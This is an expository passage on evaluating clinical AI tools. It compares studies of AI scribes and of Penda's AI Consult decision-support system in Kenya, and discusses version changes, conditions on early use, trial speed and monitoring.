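An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's note. Murray, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, tested scribes with nine family doctors in a mock clinic in Toronto, where members of the research team played the patients. Each doctor saw four patients, two with a scribe and two without. Documentation took up 36.3% of the appointment without a scribe and 11.2% with one.

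That figure from Murray and colleagues includes time spent typing, handwriting and pasting, but not reading the draft. The time from the end of the conversation to the finished note was longer with a scribe (209 seconds versus 155), although this could be chance. Whole appointments were about a minute shorter with a scribe, which could also easily be chance. Every doctor saw the first patient in each pair without a scribe and the second with one, so practice or tiredness may have affected the results.

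Their paper came out after the first large trials, but it is typical of the small studies that usually come before them. The table compares it with studies of scribes in real clinics.

| Study | Design | Time spent on notes | Burnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murray and colleagues | 9 doctors, simulated patients | 69% less, not counting time spent reading the draft | Not reported |
| *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* | Pilot in one medical group, 79 clinicians | 13.6 minutes less per day among frequent users | No significant change |
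| *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* | Before and after 30 days of use, 263 clinicians | Less time on notes after hours | Fell from 51.9% to 38.8% |
| *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) | Randomised trial, 238 doctors, two scribes | 9.5% less with one scribe, no significant change with the other | Scores improved slightly with both |

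The time savings were considerably smaller in the randomised trial. Doctors with a scribe called Nabla spent 9.5% less time writing notes than doctors without a scribe (95% interval 1.8% to 17.2%). With Microsoft's DAX Copilot, the reduction was 1.7%, and the interval ran from 9.4% less time to 5.9% more.

The laboratory and clinic results differ partly because the researchers measured different things. The nine doctors in Toronto used a scribe whenever the researchers told them to, while those in the trial could choose and used Nabla in only 29.5% of visits. If the whole saving came from those visits, and their notes were of ordinary length, Nabla cut writing time in them by about a third, which is still only half the laboratory figure. A hospital deciding whether to buy scribes needs to know the smaller, overall effect, because its doctors won't use them for every patient either.

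The well-being results held up better. In the before-and-after study, burnout fell steeply, but the study had no comparison group, so some of the fall could have come from enthusiasm for a new tool or a quieter month. In the randomised trial, both groups with scribes improved by almost 3 points more than the comparison group on a measure of burnout and working conditions with a 40-point range. These were secondary outcomes, and the investigators want larger trials to confirm them.

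A second randomised trial, at the University of Wisconsin, had work exhaustion as one of its main outcomes. Consultant360, a medical news site, reports that the trial had 66 participants and lasted 24 weeks. According to UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being*, scribes reduced burnout and the time spent on notes. Doctors in both trials knew whether they had a scribe, which can affect how they answer questions about stress, so the true benefit may be smaller.

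Early studies seem to have been right that doctors feel better with AI scribes, but time saved may not be the main reason. Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* describes a later study that also found modest time savings, along with about half an extra patient visit a week. The study's senior author, Rebecca Mishuris, said the time savings were unlikely to fully explain the fall in burnout seen in earlier research.

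### AI Consult in Kenya

AI Consult reviews a clinician's notes and comments on the diagnosis, tests and treatment. Its first version, which Penda introduced in February 2024, commented only when the clinician clicked a button. Penda's own quality team checked 100 randomly chosen cases and rated the responses from 1 (actively harmful) to 5 (outstanding). It gave 64 of them a 5, 21 a 4 and 14 a 3, and could not assess the remaining case. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) reports that clinicians rated 31% of the responses, and that 99.5% of those ratings were a thumbs up.

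In the larger review of the same version, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, physicians found harmful recommendations in 7.8% of cases and a major safety concern in 2.5%. At those rates, the chance of finding none in the 99 cases that Penda's team could assess would be about 1 in 3,000 for harmful recommendations and 8% for major concerns.

Chance therefore probably does not explain why the audit found nothing. Penda's team may have been more lenient than the physicians, or the cases may have differed, since the physicians looked only at the longest of the tool's four types of response. The clinicians' approval is easier to explain, because people who ask for advice on a difficult case often struggle to notice when the advice is wrong.

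The small studies were much better at showing Penda how to redesign the tool. Obong'o and colleagues interviewed staff and found that clinicians mostly used AI Consult for cases they considered difficult, so the tool could not help when a clinician was confident but wrong. The researchers recommended looking for alternatives to a system that clinicians have to ask for help. Penda's second version runs automatically and shows green for no concerns, yellow for advice the clinician may open, and red for a warning the clinician must acknowledge.

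Penda first planned to run the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. Tests showed that by then clinicians had often explained the next steps to the patient and found it awkward to take them back, so Penda moved the check to the moment when the clinician finishes a section of the notes. Testers also waited for warnings that never came, so Penda added a green tick. These are typical formative findings, and it did not take many people to discover them.

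Penda then gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians. In the first month, the tool became very slow when many clinicians used it at once, a problem that testing had missed, and Penda had to rewrite part of the software. Clinicians with the tool left almost as many red warnings unresolved as those without it. Penda responded with coaching and told each clinician how they compared with their colleagues.

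Korom and colleagues compared nearly 40,000 visits to clinicians with and without AI Consult. Physicians who did not know which group a visit came from rated a random sample of 5,666. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. In follow-up calls, the share of patients who still felt unwell did not differ significantly (3.8% with the tool and 4.3% without it). OpenAI, which supplied the underlying model, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

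The randomised trial by Agweyu and colleagues began a few days after this rollout ended and included 103 clinicians. Its main outcome was treatment failure among patients within 14 days, such as coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care or receiving the wrong drug. This happened to 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had AI Consult and 2.0% of the others.

After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the result favoured the tool but was not statistically significant. It was compatible with a range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Paperwork was still better with the tool. In a review of 2,000 visits, expert physicians rated the diagnoses, notes and treatment plans of clinicians with AI Consult more highly.

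The trial confirmed that AI Consult improves what clinicians write and decide, but did not show that patients recover more often. One explanation is that the benefit to patients is real but too small for this trial to detect. The team had optimistically planned for the tool to halve treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. Most people who visit these clinics recover anyway, so even a good tool can prevent few failures. Some clinicians in the comparison group had probably used the first version of the tool and may have learned from it.

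Another reason is that clinicians often did not fully follow the advice. The experts rated 92% of 1,000 red warnings as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians fully followed 19.5% and partly followed another 57.3%. The trial added no incentives to use the tool. The earlier rollout measured the combined effect of AI Consult and Penda's coaching, and the coaching may have mattered a lot.

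Independent reviewers attributed none of the 33 hospital admissions or deaths during the trial to the tool. Agweyu and colleagues warn that this does not show the tool is as safe as ordinary care. They report an estimate that detecting modest differences in such rare events would take more than 100,000 patients.

### When the system changes after the study

The version of AI Consult used in the trial differed from the one clinicians had described in interviews. Such changes are normal, and Vasey and colleagues list them among the difficulties of early studies of AI in healthcare. Some findings are more likely than others to still apply after such a change.

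The finding that confident clinicians don't ask for help held up in the trial, because it concerns clinicians and would probably be true with any model. The rate of harmful advice did not carry over to the trial, where experts judged 4.2% of the red warnings to be at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. That figure can't be compared with the earlier 7.8%, because the reviewers, the rating scale and the type of response were all different.

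| What changes | Findings that probably still apply | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| The model | When people need help, and problems with the controls | Errors, tone, realism and response time |
| The prompt | The same | Errors, length and tone of answers, and how often warnings appear |
| The interface | Errors, if the model still receives the same information | Whether people notice, understand and act on the output |
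| The users or the setting | Faults that anyone would run into | Usability, acceptance and errors on local cases |

Changing a prompt can matter as much as changing the model. An early prompt for AI Consult produced red warnings whenever the patient's history lacked details that Penda's clinicians did not normally record. Penda rewrote the prompt without changing the model.

The FDA's example of a better lesion detector fits this table only if its output still looks the same to the doctor. A chatbot's words are a large part of what the user sees, so a new model can make the answers longer, more confident or harder to follow even if the screen layout stays the same. It would be sensible to treat such differences as a change to the interface.

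If the virtual cancer patient ran on a new model, the clinicians' wish for pauses and interruptions would still apply, and so would their view that lung cancer is a suitable subject. The team would have to repeat the realism ratings, and probably the SUS, once users speak to the patient instead of pressing a button.

A team can retest each new version without starting over by saving the cases in which experts found faults, running them through the new version, and asking two or three experts to compare the old and new answers without knowing which is which. This will catch old faults that return but will probably miss new kinds of fault, so the team should add fresh cases every time. US law also lets medical device manufacturers agree on certain updates with the FDA in advance, if they describe the changes and how they will test them.

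Evidence from these studies is useful only if readers know which version of the system people used. Agweyu and colleagues published their prompt and settings and named the model as the May 2025 release of GPT-4o. But the trial began on 22 April, so either the release date is an error or the first patients' clinicians used an earlier release.

### Conditions on early use

A good expert study can justify limited use of the system to gather further evidence. The conditions on that use should be based on what the study did not establish. The table lists possible conditions for the virtual patient, assuming the team has already run many live conversations without students and fixed the faults it found.

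| Condition | Example for the virtual patient |
|---|---|
| Named users | Forty medical students on one communication course, and nobody else |
| Supervision | A teacher is present, reads every transcript and discusses it with the student |
| Frozen version | The team keeps the same model, prompts, voice and animation for the whole course |
| Stopping rule | The course stops using the simulator after a second serious fault in the first 40 conversations |
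| Next evaluation | The team reports by a fixed date, and permission to use the simulator ends on that date unless the medical school renews it |

Stopping the course after two serious faults is a compromise. If serious faults occur in 10% of conversations, the course has a 92% chance of stopping within the first 40. If they occur in only 1%, it has about a 6% chance of stopping unnecessarily in that time. Stopping after one fault would be safer, but it would end a third of courses even at the 1% rate. The team also has to define a serious fault beforehand, such as a simulated patient that rewards a student for hiding the diagnosis.

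For systems used on patients, the rule should be stricter and someone outside the team should apply it. In the AI Consult trial, an independent board reviewed safety after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend suspending the trial.

Supervision only helps if the supervisor can spot errors and has time to look for them. With the first version of AI Consult, clinicians made the final decision in every case, yet more than half of the harmful recommendations still ended up in their notes. A team therefore can't rely on a doctor's review as a safeguard unless it measures how often doctors catch mistakes.

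A version is easier to freeze when an institution can run the model itself. The virtual patient uses Gemma 3, which a university can store and run on its own computers. AI Consult relied on a model that OpenAI runs, so Penda depended on OpenAI to keep the same release available.

Teams will find little existing guidance on such conditions. Most of the frameworks that López Medina and colleagues reviewed did not address human oversight, and only a third addressed how governance should adapt as a system changes.

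### Are trials too slow for AI?

AI Consult illustrates the case against long sequences of trials. The journal accepted the trial paper in June 2026, almost a year after the last patient enrolled, and by then OpenAI had released several stronger models. Agweyu and colleagues call their result a "temporal benchmark" and expect newer versions to do better. If a system works, delaying it also harms patients. Korom and colleagues estimate that AI Consult would prevent diagnostic errors in 22,000 visits a year at Penda alone, so keeping it from half of the clinicians for a few months could mean thousands of avoidable errors.

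But the trial enrolled its patients in only 12 weeks, and most of the delay came from analysis, writing and peer review. Korom and colleagues published the results of Penda's rollout about three months after it ended. A team can also share results with decision-makers before journal publication.

A randomised trial need not delay deployment much, because few organisations can give a new system to everyone on the same day. If they choose at random who gets it first, the people still waiting form a comparison group. Penda did this, using records that its clinics collected anyway. In the Wisconsin scribe trial, researchers randomly assigned practitioners to one of three sequences of scribe use, each lasting six weeks. In this design, called a stepped wedge, groups start at different times and everyone has the system by the end.

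It is better to randomise early, because a fair comparison group is hard to find once people no longer want to work without the tool. METR's second experiment with programmers ran into this problem, and doctors may also become unwilling to work without AI scribes.

The argument from better models also holds only if the model is what limits the benefit. For AI Consult, much of the problem was that clinicians did not act on good advice and that few patients fared badly anyway. A stronger model would not solve either problem by itself, so the trial is still useful to Penda for its next version. But if a simulated patient gives students the wrong reactions, a better model might change the result completely, and an old trial would soon lose its value.

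Continuous monitoring covers the versions that no trial has tested. Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red warning, based on more than 8,000 model responses a day. A sudden rise after an update would be a clear reason to investigate. A fall would be ambiguous, because clinicians might be giving better care or might only have learned what to write to clear the warning. Monitoring also can't distinguish the effect of an update from that of a flu season or a new group of staff.

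A team can combine the two approaches by giving each major update to a random half of its users for a few weeks and comparing their results with the other half's. This shows whether the new version is better or worse than the old one, but not whether either is better than no AI. It would also miss slow effects, such as clinicians losing skills they no longer practise, which Agweyu and colleagues raise as a possible drawback of relying on such tools. To detect lost skills, a team would have to test some clinicians without the system from time to time.
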